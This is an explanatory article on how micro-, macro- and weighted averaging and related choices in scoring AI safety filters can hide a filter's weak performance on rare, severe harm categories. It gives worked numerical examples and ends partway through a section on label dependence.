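# How multi-label scoring can hide weak harm categories in AI safety metrics

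## What does a safety filter's score measure?

A safety filter is a model that judges whether a prompt, an answer or an AI agent's action is harmful. Many sources call it a guard or guardrail model. It runs beside a system such as a chatbot or a coding agent, and its verdict helps decide whether a message goes through, goes to a human reviewer or is blocked. The filter's policy lists the kinds of harm it should look for, called harm categories, such as violence, fraud, self-harm and chemical weapons. The full list is the filter's taxonomy.

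Developers and benchmark makers test filters on hundreds or thousands of messages and often publish the result as one number. A filter can score well overall and still miss most of the messages about one rare and severe harm, even though a reader may assume that a high score covers every category in the policy. This can happen because of how the published figure is calculated from the filter's raw output.

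### Where a filter sits and what it returns

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with the filter developer NVIDIA, distinguishes input guards from output guards. An input guard checks the user's prompt before it reaches the main model, so it can stop a jailbreak (an attempt to talk the model out of its rules) early and avoid running the main model. An output guard checks the answer before the user sees it, because an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful reply. Some products use only one of the two. Timing also varies between filters. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, describes some that wait for the whole response and others that check it token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

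Agents add a third place to look for harm. They act through tools, so the harm may be in a command rather than in anything the user reads. OpenAI's moderation service covers the arguments an agent passes to a tool and the output the tool returns, but not the tool's name or description.

Filters also differ in what they return, as Mozilla.ai's documentation for its library of filters shows. *Nemotron Content Safety* has 22 categories but returns only "harmful" or "unharmful", once for the prompt and once for the response. Meta's *Llama Guard* returns "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories, with no numeric score. *DuoGuard* returns 12 probabilities, one per category. A text fails if any exceeds 0.5, and the overall risk score is the highest of the 12. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists as outputs an overall flag and, for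 each of 13 categories, a flag and a score.

A filter's output format limits what anyone can test. If the filter reports only whether a message is harmful, a tester can count how many self-harm messages it flagged, as long as the test set labels them, but cannot check whether it flagged them as self-harm or as something else.

These formats correspond to different classification tasks. A binary task has two possible answers, here safe and unsafe. A multi-class task has more possible answers but allows exactly one per item, such as "fraud", "self-harm" or "safe". A multi-label task requires a separate yes-or-no decision for every category, so one item may have several labels or none. The multi-label task suits harm best because a single threat can be both hateful and violent. However, much published testing scores filters on the binary task.

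### One message, five decisions

*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-label filter for Polish text with five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The filter scores each category independently between 0 and 1. The true labels come from volunteers, seven or eight per text on average. A text belongs to a category if at least 60% of them put it there, so the labels the filter has to match depend on a chosen cut-off.

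In a hypothetical example, a user writes, angrily but without swearing, that they want to steal prescription pills to overdose. The true labels are crime and self-harm. A filter of this kind flags a category when its score exceeds a threshold, here 0.5.

| Category | True label | Filter's score | Flagged? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | no | 0.03 | no | true negative (TN) |
| Vulgarity | no | 0.56 | yes | false positive (FP) |
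| Sexual content | no | 0.01 | no | true negative (TN) |
| Crime | yes | 0.82 | yes | true positive (TP) |
| Self-harm | yes | 0.34 | no | false negative (FN) |

A true positive is a correct flag, a false positive is a false alarm, a false negative is a missed harm, and a true negative is a correct decision not to flag. This message produced all four. If a tester checks only whether the filter called the message unsafe, the five results become one true positive, and the missed self-harm label no longer appears in the record.

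That label can matter a lot in practice. Wróbel and colleagues intend their filter to trigger suitable responses, such as support resources for self-harm, instead of plain blocking. A system built that way would respond to the user in the example as it would to a thief.

### The rates built from the four counts

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 messages, of which 40 concern self-harm and 960 are safe. A category's support is the number of items that truly belong to it, here 40, and its prevalence is their share of all items, here 4%. The filter flags 50 messages, 30 of them correctly. That gives 30 true positives (TP), 20 false positives (FP), 10 false negatives (FN) and 940 true negatives (TN).

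Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, which here is 30/40, or 75%. Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged items that are harmful, which is 30/50, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is 60/90, or 0.67. The false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of safe items that the filter flags, which is 20/960, or about 2%. The same formulas work for one category in a taxonomy, where the "negatives" are all the items outside that category, harmful or not.

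Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 97% here. A filter that never flagged anything would reach 96%, so accuracy is not very informative when one outcome dominates. It can also hide a filter's tendency to flag too much. *Jev-Guard* (2026), which presents a filter for agent actions, reports 91.78% accuracy over 79,987 cases. In the content-safety part of that test, accuracy was 85.20%, yet the filter wrongly flagged 54.31% of the safe examples. The published error rates imply that only about a quarter of the cases in that part were safe, so the high error rate on them had a limited effect on accuracy.

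Precision and F1 also change with prevalence, even when the filter stays the same. Rodriguez (2026) works through a classifier with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. If 1% of items are harmful, then in 10,000 messages it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise 495 false alarms, so its precision is only 16%. On a test set that is 43.7% harmful, the share in one of the public sets used in *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), the same classifier's precision rises to 94% and its F1 rises from 0.28 to 0.94. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same because recall is calculated only from harmful items and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones.

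A tester needs safe items to measure a false-positive rate. Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful Polish prompts, has almost none. Górski and colleagues found that their own filter, with thresholds fitted on this set, had an F1 of 0.932 on it, pooled over all categories. With the same thresholds, the filter flagged every safe text in another test set as crime.

Real traffic contains plenty of safe messages, but it comes without labels, so someone has to add them. Wróbel and colleagues ran their smaller filter on 3,000 real user prompts and report a precision of 77.65% and a false-positive rate of 0.63%. These figures are consistent with 85 flagged prompts, 66 of them rightly flagged and 19 wrongly. But 19 is 0.63% of all 3,000 prompts, whereas a false-positive rate should be calculated over the safe ones only. The difference is small when most prompts are safe, but on a test set where half the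 prompts are harmful, the same calculation would halve the rate. Wróbel and colleagues compared several filters on these prompts but report no recall. Annotators did not label the prompts that no filter had flagged, so the number of harmful prompts among them is unknown.

### From a table of scores to one number

A filter with 12 categories produces a table of 12,000 scores for 1,000 messages, and a second table of the same size holds the true labels. To reduce these tables to one number, an evaluator has to make five choices, each of which can hide a failure.

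1. Choose a threshold. The self-harm score of 0.34 in the example is a miss at 0.5 and a catch at 0.3, so one threshold for every column may suit most categories and silence one whose scores run low.

2. Choose which labels count as a match. A strict evaluator gives credit only if the right category fires. A lenient one accepts any flag on a harmful item. Artificial Analysis converts every filter's native output into "safe" or "unsafe" before scoring, and *NExT-Guard* (2026) does the same with the filters it uses for comparison, including ones that name categories. There is a good practical reason for this, since filters with different taxonomies otherwise have no common scale. The price is that a self-harm label that never fires goes unnoticed as long as some other label fires in its place. Test sets lose detail in the same way: *GLiGuard* (2026) uses Aegis 2.0, a set with multi-label annotations,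 as one of its tests of whether a prompt is harmful.

3. Group the categories. OpenAI's taxonomy separates "self-harm/instructions" from "self-harm" in general. An evaluator may fold the two together for a shorter table. If instructions make up a tenth of the merged group, a filter that misses all of them can still show 90% recall for the group.

4. Average over categories. One can pool the counts of all categories (a micro-average) or take the plain mean of the categories' separate scores (a macro-average). Górski and colleagues show how far apart the two can be. On their 333-prompt portion of Gadzi Język, they scored an imaginary classifier that flags crime on every input and never flags anything else. It gets 322 labels right, raises 11 false alarms and misses all 53 labels for the other four categories. Its micro-averaged F1 is 0.910. Its macro-averaged F1 is 0.197.

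5. Average over test sets. Artificial Analysis gives its three sets equal weight, so that the 450 prompts of XSTest, a hand-built set meant to catch filters that block too much, count as much as 5,083 real user prompts from ToxicChat. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) weights by size instead. One of its filters averages 79.7 over five text sets under that rule, and with equal weights the same five scores would average 81.3. Neither rule is wrong, but a category that appears mainly in one small set will nearly vanish under the second.

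The order of these steps matters because a later step can't restore information that an earlier one dropped. For instance, after reducing each row to "safe" or "unsafe", the evaluator can no longer compute a macro-average over the filter's own category labels.

Some publishers report more than a single overall score. Mozilla.ai gives one figure per test set, reporting an F1 of 0.84 for *Llama Guard* on OpenAI's moderation set and 0.76 on Aegis. OpenAI reports 13 categories separately, with results ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. These figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds and so avoids choosing one. They are still not strictly comparable with one another, because precision depends on how common each category is in the test data.

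### Rarity and severity

None of the formulas above contains a term for how severe a harm is. A missed insult adds one to the false negatives, and so does a missed request for help with a nerve agent. An evaluator who wants the nerve agent request to count for more has to specify that separately.

Rarity and severity are separate properties, although catastrophic requests do tend to be uncommon. In the data that Wróbel and colleagues collected, self-harm accounts for 11.6% of the texts and vulgarity for 6.0%, so the more severe category is about twice as common as the milder one.

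How rare a category is also depends on the dataset. Crime makes up 4.5% of that dataset and 97.1% of Gadzi Język. Neither figure measures how often people ask a Polish chatbot for help with a crime, because Wróbel and colleagues deliberately balanced their data so that about 45% of it is harmful or potentially so, and Gadzi Język consists of harmful prompts by design. By comparison, ToxicChat, which was drawn from a public chatbot demo, is about 7% toxic.

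Test makers have good reason not to match the proportions of harm in real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is about language models rather than filters, but the sampling problem is the same. The method replays past conversations with a new model to estimate how often bad behaviour will occur, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of a million messages would contain about five cases. For harms that are both rare and severe, OpenAI therefore keeps targeted tests, with prompts picked for difficulty or severity, which contain far more of the harm than real traffic does.

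A harm category can also be rare in a test set but common in use. Only four of the 520 prompts in Gadzi Język are vulgar, but that doesn't mean chatbot users seldom swear. A filter could miss all four with almost no effect on its pooled score, and then make the same mistake every day in use.

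## How do micro- and macro-averaging treat a rare harm?

A micro-average pools the counts of all harm categories before computing a score, while a macro-average is the plain mean of the categories' separate scores. Metz, Spolaôr and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing published multi-label classifier performance measures*, define both operations for any score built from true and false positives and negatives. For F1 with K categories, the formulas are:

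Micro F1 = 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN), where each Σ adds up all K categories.

Macro F1 = (F1 of category 1 + F1 of category 2 + ... + F1 of category K) / K.

### A filter that misses nine requests in ten

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 safe messages and 1,000 harmful ones, and each harmful message belongs to one of four categories. The filter decides yes or no separately for each category. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all its false alarms fall on safe messages.

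| Category | Support | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 600 | 570 | 30 | 30 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Harassment | 300 | 285 | 15 | 15 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Self-harm | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| Chemical weapons | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.182 |
| Micro-average | 1,000 | 937 | 55 | 63 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.941 |
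| Macro-average | | | | | 0.948 | 0.725 | 0.744 |

The filter catches only one of the ten requests about chemical weapons, yet its micro F1 is high, at 1,874/1,992, or 0.941. Micro F1 would be 0.940 if the filter caught none of the ten and 0.946 if it caught all of them, a difference of about half a percentage point. Macro F1 would rise from 0.699 to 0.949 between the same two cases.

Metz and colleagues point out, however, that micro- and macro-averaged accuracy are always equal, because every category has the same denominator, here 2,000 messages. Ranking the categories by accuracy would also put the filter's worst category, chemical weapons, at the top. The filter makes 9 wrong decisions out of 2,000 about chemical weapons, an accuracy of 99.55%, and 60 about fraud, an accuracy of 97%.

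### The test set decides the weights

The reason micro F1 barely moves is easiest to see in recall. A category's true positives equal its support times its recall, so pooled recall is a weighted mean of the category recalls:

Micro recall = Σ (category support / total support) × category recall.

In the example, micro recall is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.937. Chemical weapons has a weight of 1% because the test maker collected ten such messages out of 1,000. If the supports were reversed (10 messages on fraud, 90 on harassment, 300 on self-harm and 600 on chemical weapons), the same four recalls would give a micro recall of 0.425.

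Micro F1 is also a weighted mean, but its weights depend on the filter as well as the test set. Each category's weight is proportional to its support plus the number of times the filter flags it, so a rare category counts for even less when the filter seldom flags it. Chemical weapons has 10 messages and 1 flag, so its weight is 11/1,992, or 0.55%. If the filter had flagged all ten messages, the weight would have been about 1%.

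The choice between micro- and macro-averaging can decide which system looks best. *Retrieval-Augmented Classification of Environmental Mitigations in Hydropower Licensing Documents* (Yoon, Ruggles and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that sort paragraphs of US dam licences into 135 kinds of environmental obligation. As in safety filtering, a paragraph may belong to several categories or none, and many categories are rare. One system was a classifier trained on labelled paragraphs. Another looked up the definitions of likely categories and asked a large language model which ones applied.

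Eight of the categories in the test set had at most five training examples, and the trained classifier scored an F1 of zero on all of them. It still had a higher micro F1 than the system that used definitions (0.477 against 0.416), so anyone choosing between them on micro F1 would have picked the classifier even though it missed all eight categories. Macro F1 reversed the order, with 0.141 for the definition-based system and 0.129 for the classifier. A hybrid of the two scored higher than both on each average.

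### Weighted F1 sits close to the micro-average

Weighted F1 is a third way to average. It takes the F1 of each category, as macro F1 does, but weights it by support:

Weighted F1 = Σ (category support / total support) × category F1.

Weighted F1 is 0.937 in the four-category example, almost the same as micro F1. Weighting by support removes the protection that macro-averaging gave rare categories. The documentation of scikit-learn's *f1_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, could suggest otherwise, because it says that weighting alters the macro-average "to account for label imbalance". It also warns that the result may lie outside the range between precision and recall.

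Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves that weighted F1 is not monotonic, meaning that an additional error can raise it. For example, a filter that assigns exactly one category to each message might label 10 fraud messages correctly, call all 45 harassment messages self-harm, and call all 45 self-harm messages harassment. Fraud has an F1 of 1 and a weight of 10%, and the other categories have an F1 of 0, so weighted F1 is 0.100. If the filter then labels an eleventh fraud message as self-harm, the F1 for fraud drops to 0.952, but its weight rises to 11/101, so weighted F1 rises to 0.104. Accuracy falls, as it should, from 10.0% to 9.9%.

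This matters less in practice than it might seem. In Opitz's expression for the effect of an extra error, the only positive term can't exceed 0.5, so an error can't raise a weighted F1 that is already above 0.5. The effect also requires a change in the test set. When two filters classify the same messages, turning a right decision into a wrong one never raises weighted F1. The more serious objection to weighted F1 is that it gives chemical weapons a weight of 1%, as micro recall does. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to plain accuracy.

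### How much does macro-averaging help?

Macro-averaging exposes some failures that pooling hides. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, tested a way of labelling Reuters news articles with a language model. When a single prompt listed all the labels and left a blank for each answer, the model assigned the alphabetically first label to every article. When Kumar asked about each label in a separate prompt, macro F1 rose from 10.9% to 38.2%, while micro F1 stayed essentially the same.

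But macro-averaging dilutes a failure in one category more as the taxonomy grows, because each of K categories has a weight of 1/K. If thirteen categories have an F1 of 0.95 and the fourteenth has an F1 of zero, macro F1 is 13 × 0.95 / 14, or 0.88. A filter with an F1 of 0.88 in every category would get the same score, so few readers would suspect a complete failure in one category. The table shows how the score changes with the number of categories when one fails completely and the rest score 0.95.

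| Categories | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 14 | 0.88 |
| 22 | 0.91 |
| 135 | 0.94 |

The gap between the two averages doesn't reliably reveal a weak category either. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) work through a classifier with three classes of 50, 30 and 20 items that finds only half of the smallest class. Micro F1 is 80.0% and macro F1 is 75.7%, a gap that could easily seem ordinary. Baygin and colleagues conclude that macro F1 makes the imbalance easier to notice, but that only the per-class results show where the errors are.

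Equal weights also make macro F1 sensitive to single messages. In the four-category example, catching two requests about chemical weapons instead of one raises macro F1 from 0.744 to 0.782, but changes micro F1 by less than 0.001. A macro-average therefore responds to changes in a rare category, but those changes may be partly due to chance in a handful of messages.

### Several different scores share the name "macro F1"

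A reader who finds a macro F1 in a report can't be sure how the evaluator computed it. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in the research literature under that name:

Averaged F1 = the mean of the categories' F1 scores.

F1 of averages = 2 × mean precision × mean recall / (mean precision + mean recall).

The macro F1 of 0.744 in the four-category example is an averaged F1. The F1 of averages, computed from the mean precision of 0.948 and the mean recall of 0.725, is 0.821. An evaluator could therefore raise the score by almost eight percentage points without changing any of the filter's decisions. The increase comes from the perfect precision for chemical weapons, a category the filter flagged only once. The averaged F1 combines that precision only with the category's recall of 0.1, while in the F1 of averages it raises the mean precision, which is combined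 with the good recalls of the other three categories.

Opitz and Burst give an exact expression for the difference. With P and R for precision and recall, and x and y for any two categories:

Macro F1 can be computed by averaging the F1 scores of all harm categories, or by taking the F1 of their average precision and average recall. The two results differ by F1 of averages − averaged F1 = [1 / (K × Σ(P + R))] × Σ (PxRy − PyRx)² / [(Px + Rx)(Py + Ry)], where K is the number of categories, P and R are precision and recall, and the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of categories x and y. This difference is never negative, so the F1 of averages is always at least as high as the averaged F1.

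The last sum covers every ordered pair of categories and leaves out any category whose precision and recall are both zero. Since each term is a square divided by a positive number, the F1 of averages is never the lower of the two scores. The two scores are equal when all categories have the same ratio of precision to recall. In the example, that ratio is close to 1 for fraud, harassment and self-harm, but it is 10 for chemical weapons. This difference accounts for nearly all of the gap between the scores.

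The gap between averaged F1 and the F1 of averages can approach 0.5. The proof shows that, for any set of precisions and recalls, every category can be moved to one of two extremes without narrowing the gap. The extremes are perfect precision with zero recall and zero precision with perfect recall. Both give an F1 of zero, so averaged F1 is also zero. If s of the K categories have perfect precision and the other r have perfect recall, mean precision is s/K and mean recall is r/K. These add up to 1, so the F1 of averages is 2rs/K². It is largest when half the categories are at each extreme, where it equals 0.5. (For an odd number of categories, the limit is slightly lower, 0.5 − 1/(2K²).) No real classifier reaches these extremes, but Opitz and Burst construct ones that come as close as one likes. In one example with two classes, a classifier gets 100 items of each class right and mistakes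 10,000 items of one class for the other. The averaged F1 is 0.02 and the F1 of averages is 0.505. When the same 10,000 errors are split evenly between the classes, both formulas give 0.02.

The choice of formula can also change which filter scores higher. Suppose a second filter does as well as the one in the example on fraud, harassment and self-harm, but on chemical weapons it catches two of the ten messages and raises six false alarms. Its averaged F1 is 0.754, slightly above the first filter's 0.744. Its F1 of averages is 0.755, far below the first filter's 0.821. It is debatable whether the extra catch is worth six false alarms, but the two formulas rank the filters differently, and someone who reads only "macro F1" won't know which formula was used.

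Opitz and Burst generated 1,000 random tests in which 95% of the items belonged to one class, and classified the items by guessing. The two formulas' scores typically differed by 0.13, and their rankings of the classifiers agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.69. In simulations with better classifiers and less skewed data, the scores differed by at most about two percentage points. So the formulas diverge most when precision and recall are far apart within categories, which is common for a rare harm that a filter hardly ever flags. Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1, and ask researchers to at least specify which formula they use.

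Opitz examined 42 papers that describe shared tasks, competitions in which research teams build systems for the same classification problem. Macro F1 was the most common score, but only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula for the score they used. One team reported that it trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers averaged precision and recall across classes before calculating F1.

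Even with the same formula, evaluators can average over different things. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark of security filters for language models, macro-averages over source datasets, not kinds of harm. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which is about language models as judges, averages over the positive and negative classes, which for a safety filter would be "unsafe" and "safe". If each false alarm in the four-category example fell on a different safe message, this version of macro F1 would be 0.941, the same as micro F1 to three decimals. A publisher could truthfully report that macro F1 for a filter that misses nine out of ten requests about chemical weapons.

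### Why prevalence affects macro F1 but not macro recall

People often choose a macro-average to treat all categories equally. Opitz breaks this goal down into five properties that a score may have. A score is monotonic if a correct decision never lowers it and a wrong one never raises it. It is class-sensitive if the effect of a decision can depend on the class. It is decomposable if it is an unweighted mean of scores for the separate classes. It is prevalence-invariant if it stays the same when some classes become more or less common, as long as the classifier handles each class as before. It has chance correction if the best score that random guessing can get depends only on the number of classes.

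| Score | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Chance correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Macro recall | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Macro precision | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Averaged F1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| F1 of averages | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | no |

Opitz's analysis covers single-label tasks, in which each item has exactly one true class and one predicted class. Each error in such a task is a false negative for one class and a false positive for another, so micro precision, micro recall and micro F1 all equal accuracy. In a multi-label task, the total numbers of false positives and false negatives can differ, as in the four-category example, which has 55 false positives and 63 false negatives.

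Macro recall is the only one of these six scores with all five properties. Prevalence does not affect it because each category's recall depends only on the items in that category. F1 also depends on false positives, which come from items outside the category, so averaged F1 changes with prevalence.

The test maker largely controls one part of that mix, the number of safe messages. If the test set in the example had 10,000 safe messages instead of 1,000, with the same false-positive rates, the false positives would rise to 300 for fraud, 150 for harassment and 100 for self-harm. Averaged F1 would fall from 0.744 to 0.583, while macro recall would stay at 0.725. Two published macro F1 scores from test sets with different shares of safe messages are therefore not comparable, even if both cover the same categories.

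Opitz offers a correction called prevalence calibration, which rescales the counts before scoring as if all classes were equally common. Accuracy then becomes macro recall, and weighted F1 becomes averaged F1. This makes scores easier to compare across test sets. But calibrated precision assumes that requests about chemical weapons are as common as requests about fraud, so an operator can't use it to predict how many of tomorrow's flags will be right.

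Chance correction doesn't carry over fully to safety filters. Metz and colleagues propose a baseline that ignores the text and always predicts the most frequent labels, using as many labels as the average item has. They found that 12.8% of published results on ten popular multi-label datasets were no better than this baseline. On the 1,000 harmful messages in the example, the baseline would flag every message as fraud. Its micro F1 would be 0.60, its macro F1 0.19 and its macro recall 0.25, which is the chance level of one in four. But a multi-label filter can apply every label to every message and get a macro recall of 1.0, so macro recall should be reported with a false-positive rate.

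A macro average is also still a mean, so a strong class can make up for a weak one. Opitz re-examined a 2017 competition in which the organisers ranked 37 systems by their macro recall in sorting tweets into positive, negative and neutral. Two systems tied for first place with 68.1%. One of them found 87.8% of the items in one class but only 51.4% in another. The fifth-placed system had a macro recall of 66.9% but found at least 64.0% of every class. Opitz considers it arguably the better choice for a user who can't predict which class will be common.

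A geometric mean, which multiplies the K recalls and takes the Kth root, penalises an uneven filter more than the ordinary mean does and keeps all five properties. It puts the fifth-placed system ahead of the uneven winner, at 66.8% to 66.5%. A harmonic mean penalises unevenness even more. In the four-category example, the ordinary mean is 0.725, the geometric mean is 0.534 and the harmonic mean is 0.303. The geometric and harmonic means both drop to zero if any category has zero recall. Otherwise, the geometric mean, like the ordinary mean, dilutes the effect of one weak category among many. With thirteen recalls of 0.95 and one of 0.10, it is 0.81.

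### Categories with no test items

A filter's taxonomy often includes harms that a given test set lacks. If the test set contains no messages about biological weapons, the filter's recall for that category is 0/0, which is undefined. Its F1 is zero if the filter flagged any message as biological weapons, and also 0/0 if it did not. The evaluator has to decide how to treat the category in the macro-average.

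Yoon and colleagues ran into this problem on a large scale. Only 53 of their 135 categories appeared in the test set, and they counted the other 82 as zero, so a flawless system would have had a macro F1 of 53/135, or about 0.39. Their best system's macro F1 of 0.160 looks low against a maximum of 1, but it corresponds to roughly 0.4 over the categories in the test set. Yoon and colleagues explain this limit, treat micro F1 as their main score partly because of it, and also report averages over the categories present.

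Suppose the taxonomy in the four-category example also includes human trafficking and biological weapons, and the test set has no messages about either. The filter never flags trafficking, but it wrongly flags three safe messages as biological weapons. The same decisions can then yield four different macro F1 scores.

| Treatment of the two categories | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Count both as 0 | 0.496 |
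| Leave out trafficking, which has no messages and no flags | 0.595 |
| Count trafficking as 1 and biological weapons as 0 | 0.663 |
| Leave out both, since neither has any messages | 0.744 |

If an evaluator doesn't choose how to score a category with no messages and no flags, the software's default applies. By default, scikit-learn scores such a category 0 and issues a warning, but a user can change the setting to count it as 1 or leave it out of the mean. TorchMetrics' *F-1 Score* also assigns 0 in version 1.0. PyTorch's *torcheval.metrics.MulticlassF1Score*, a function for single-label tasks, leaves out classes that have neither true nor predicted items. *Improvements on evaluation metrics and read/write in mldr 0.4* (2018) explains that the R package mldr follows the conventions of MULAN, an older Java library, unless the user picks another option. Kumar's definition of macro F1 leaves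 out every label without true examples, whether or not the classifier predicted it. The PyTorch and TorchMetrics functions also return a micro-average by default, so an evaluator who doesn't change the setting may never compute a macro-average.

None of these conventions measures how the filter handles an untested harm. Scoring the category as zero makes the filter look worse than anyone has shown it to be. Leaving the category out avoids that penalty, but the score then covers fewer harms than the taxonomy lists. A macro F1 is hard to interpret unless its publisher also states how many categories it averages.

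### When the micro-average is the right score

According to Opitz, accuracy estimates the chance that the classifier is right about an item drawn at random from the dataset, while macro recall estimates that chance for an item from a class drawn at random. An operator who wants to know how many errors to expect needs pooled counts, because users don't pick a harm category at random before they write a message. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, argue more generally that conflicting scores are normal, and that the choice of score should depend on the task, the makeup of the data and the consequences of each kind of error.

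Micro-averaging is the right choice when the question is about total errors and the evaluator knows the mix of traffic. For example, an operator planning a team of human reviewers needs to know how many flags to expect and how many will be correct, which can't be calculated from a macro-average. If the filter from the example receives a million messages a day, of which 10,000 are harmful, in the same proportions as in the test set, it will catch 9,370 of them and miss 630. It will also flag safe messages at the same rate as before, 55 per 1,000, which adds 54,450 false alarms. The reviewers will face about 63,800 flags a day, and roughly one in seven will be correct.

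The operator couldn't rely on the published micro F1 of 0.941 either, because half of the test set was harmful and only 1% of the traffic is. On the traffic, micro F1 would be about 0.25. Both figures are correct for their own sets of messages, but the operator needs the lower one. A pooled score is useful only if the test set matches the traffic in its share of safe messages and its mix of harms, or if the evaluator reweights the results.

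Reweighting requires the recall of each category. Opitz shows that those recalls, with an estimate of how common each category is, can also be used to predict precision in new traffic. Precision equals recall times prevalence, divided by the share of messages that the classifier flags as that category. If 100 messages in a million concern chemical weapons and the classifier flags 50 as such, a recall of 0.10 implies that 10 of the 50 flags are right. These predictions assume that the new messages in each category are about as hard to recognise as those in the test set. Old precision scores can't be used in the same way to predict new recalls.

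They also assume that the mix of requests doesn't change. If requests about chemical weapons rose from 100 a day to 1,000 while everything else stayed the same, the filter's daily misses would more than double, from 630 to 1,440. An operator couldn't predict this from a micro-average based on the old mix, but could calculate it in advance from a published recall of 0.10 for chemical weapons.

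## What changes when one message falls into several harm categories?

In the four-category example, every harmful message belonged to exactly one category, but real messages often belong to more than one. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) assembled a test set called GuardZoo, in which 35.17% of the unsafe items belong to at least two categories. A filter may detect one harm in such a message and miss another, so evaluators must decide how much credit to give a partly correct answer.

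### Five scores for one message

Suppose a taxonomy has 15 categories, and a message belongs to two of them, sexual content (common) and child exploitation (rare). The filter flags the message only as sexual content. An evaluator could score this result in five ways.

- Hamming loss is the share of the 15 yes-or-no decisions that are wrong. One is wrong here, so the loss is 1/15, or 0.067.
- Subset 0/1 loss is 0 if the predicted labels match the true ones exactly, and 1 otherwise. Here it is 1. Exact match, also known as subset accuracy, is one minus this loss.
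- The Jaccard score is the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either set, which is 1/2.
- Per-item F1 is twice the number of shared labels, divided by the number of true labels plus the number of predicted ones. That is 2/3, or 0.67.
- The safe/unsafe score counts a harmful message as caught if any category fires, so this message is caught.

The table compares this answer with others the filter could have given. Lower is better for the two losses, and higher is better for Jaccard and F1.

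| Labels the filter predicts | Hamming loss | Subset loss | Jaccard | Per-item F1 | Safe/unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content and child exploitation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | caught |
| Sexual content only | 0.067 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | caught |
| Child exploitation only | 0.067 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | caught |
| Both, plus violence | 0.067 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | caught |
| Fraud only | 0.200 | 1 | 0 | 0 | caught |
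| None | 0.133 | 1 | 0 | 0 | missed |

The second and third rows are identical because none of the five scores depends on which of the two labels the filter missed. The scores also rank bad answers differently. Labeling the message as fraud gives a worse Hamming loss than giving it no label, but it earns full credit on the safe/unsafe score.

An evaluator usually averages these scores over all messages. Zhang and Zhou, in *A Review on Multi-Label Learning Algorithms*, call such scores example-based, as opposed to label-based scores such as micro and macro F1. Every message has equal weight in an example-based average, so a failure in a rare category barely changes it, as with a micro-average.

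Hamming loss is especially uninformative when most labels are absent from most messages. It equals one minus micro-averaged accuracy, as Zhang and Zhou note, so it has the weaknesses of accuracy described earlier. Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues point out in *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) that a classifier that never predicts any label is often hard to beat on this loss. On GuardZoo, such a filter would have a Hamming loss of only about 5%. Subset loss has the opposite problem, they argue, because it is usually high and doesn't distinguish an almost correct answer from a completely wrong one. They propose a family of losses between the two that let an evaluator give extra weight to getting a particular combination of labels right.

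Wu and Zhu (2020) show in *Multi-label classification* that subset loss is at least as high as Hamming loss and at most K times as high, where K is the number of categories. With 15 categories, a Hamming loss of 2% therefore means that between 2% and 30% of messages have at least one wrong label.

Researchers also name and calculate these scores differently. Zhang and Zhou call the Jaccard score "accuracy" and calculate example-based F1 from mean precision and mean recall, whereas Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues calculate F1 for each item in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (2013). When a filter correctly leaves a safe message alone, both Jaccard and per-item F1 are 0/0. Waegeman and colleagues set F1 to 1 in this case but Jaccard to 0, so a flawless filter would average 1.0 on F1 and 0.5 on Jaccard if half the test messages were safe.

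### Why the best prediction depends on the loss

Labels are dependent when knowing one changes the probability of another. Hüllermeier and colleagues distinguish two forms. Unconditional dependence holds across the whole dataset. For example, child exploitation is more common among sexual messages than among messages in general. Conditional dependence remains after the text is taken into account. It matters when the text is ambiguous enough that even an ideal filter could only assign probabilities to the possible sets of labels.

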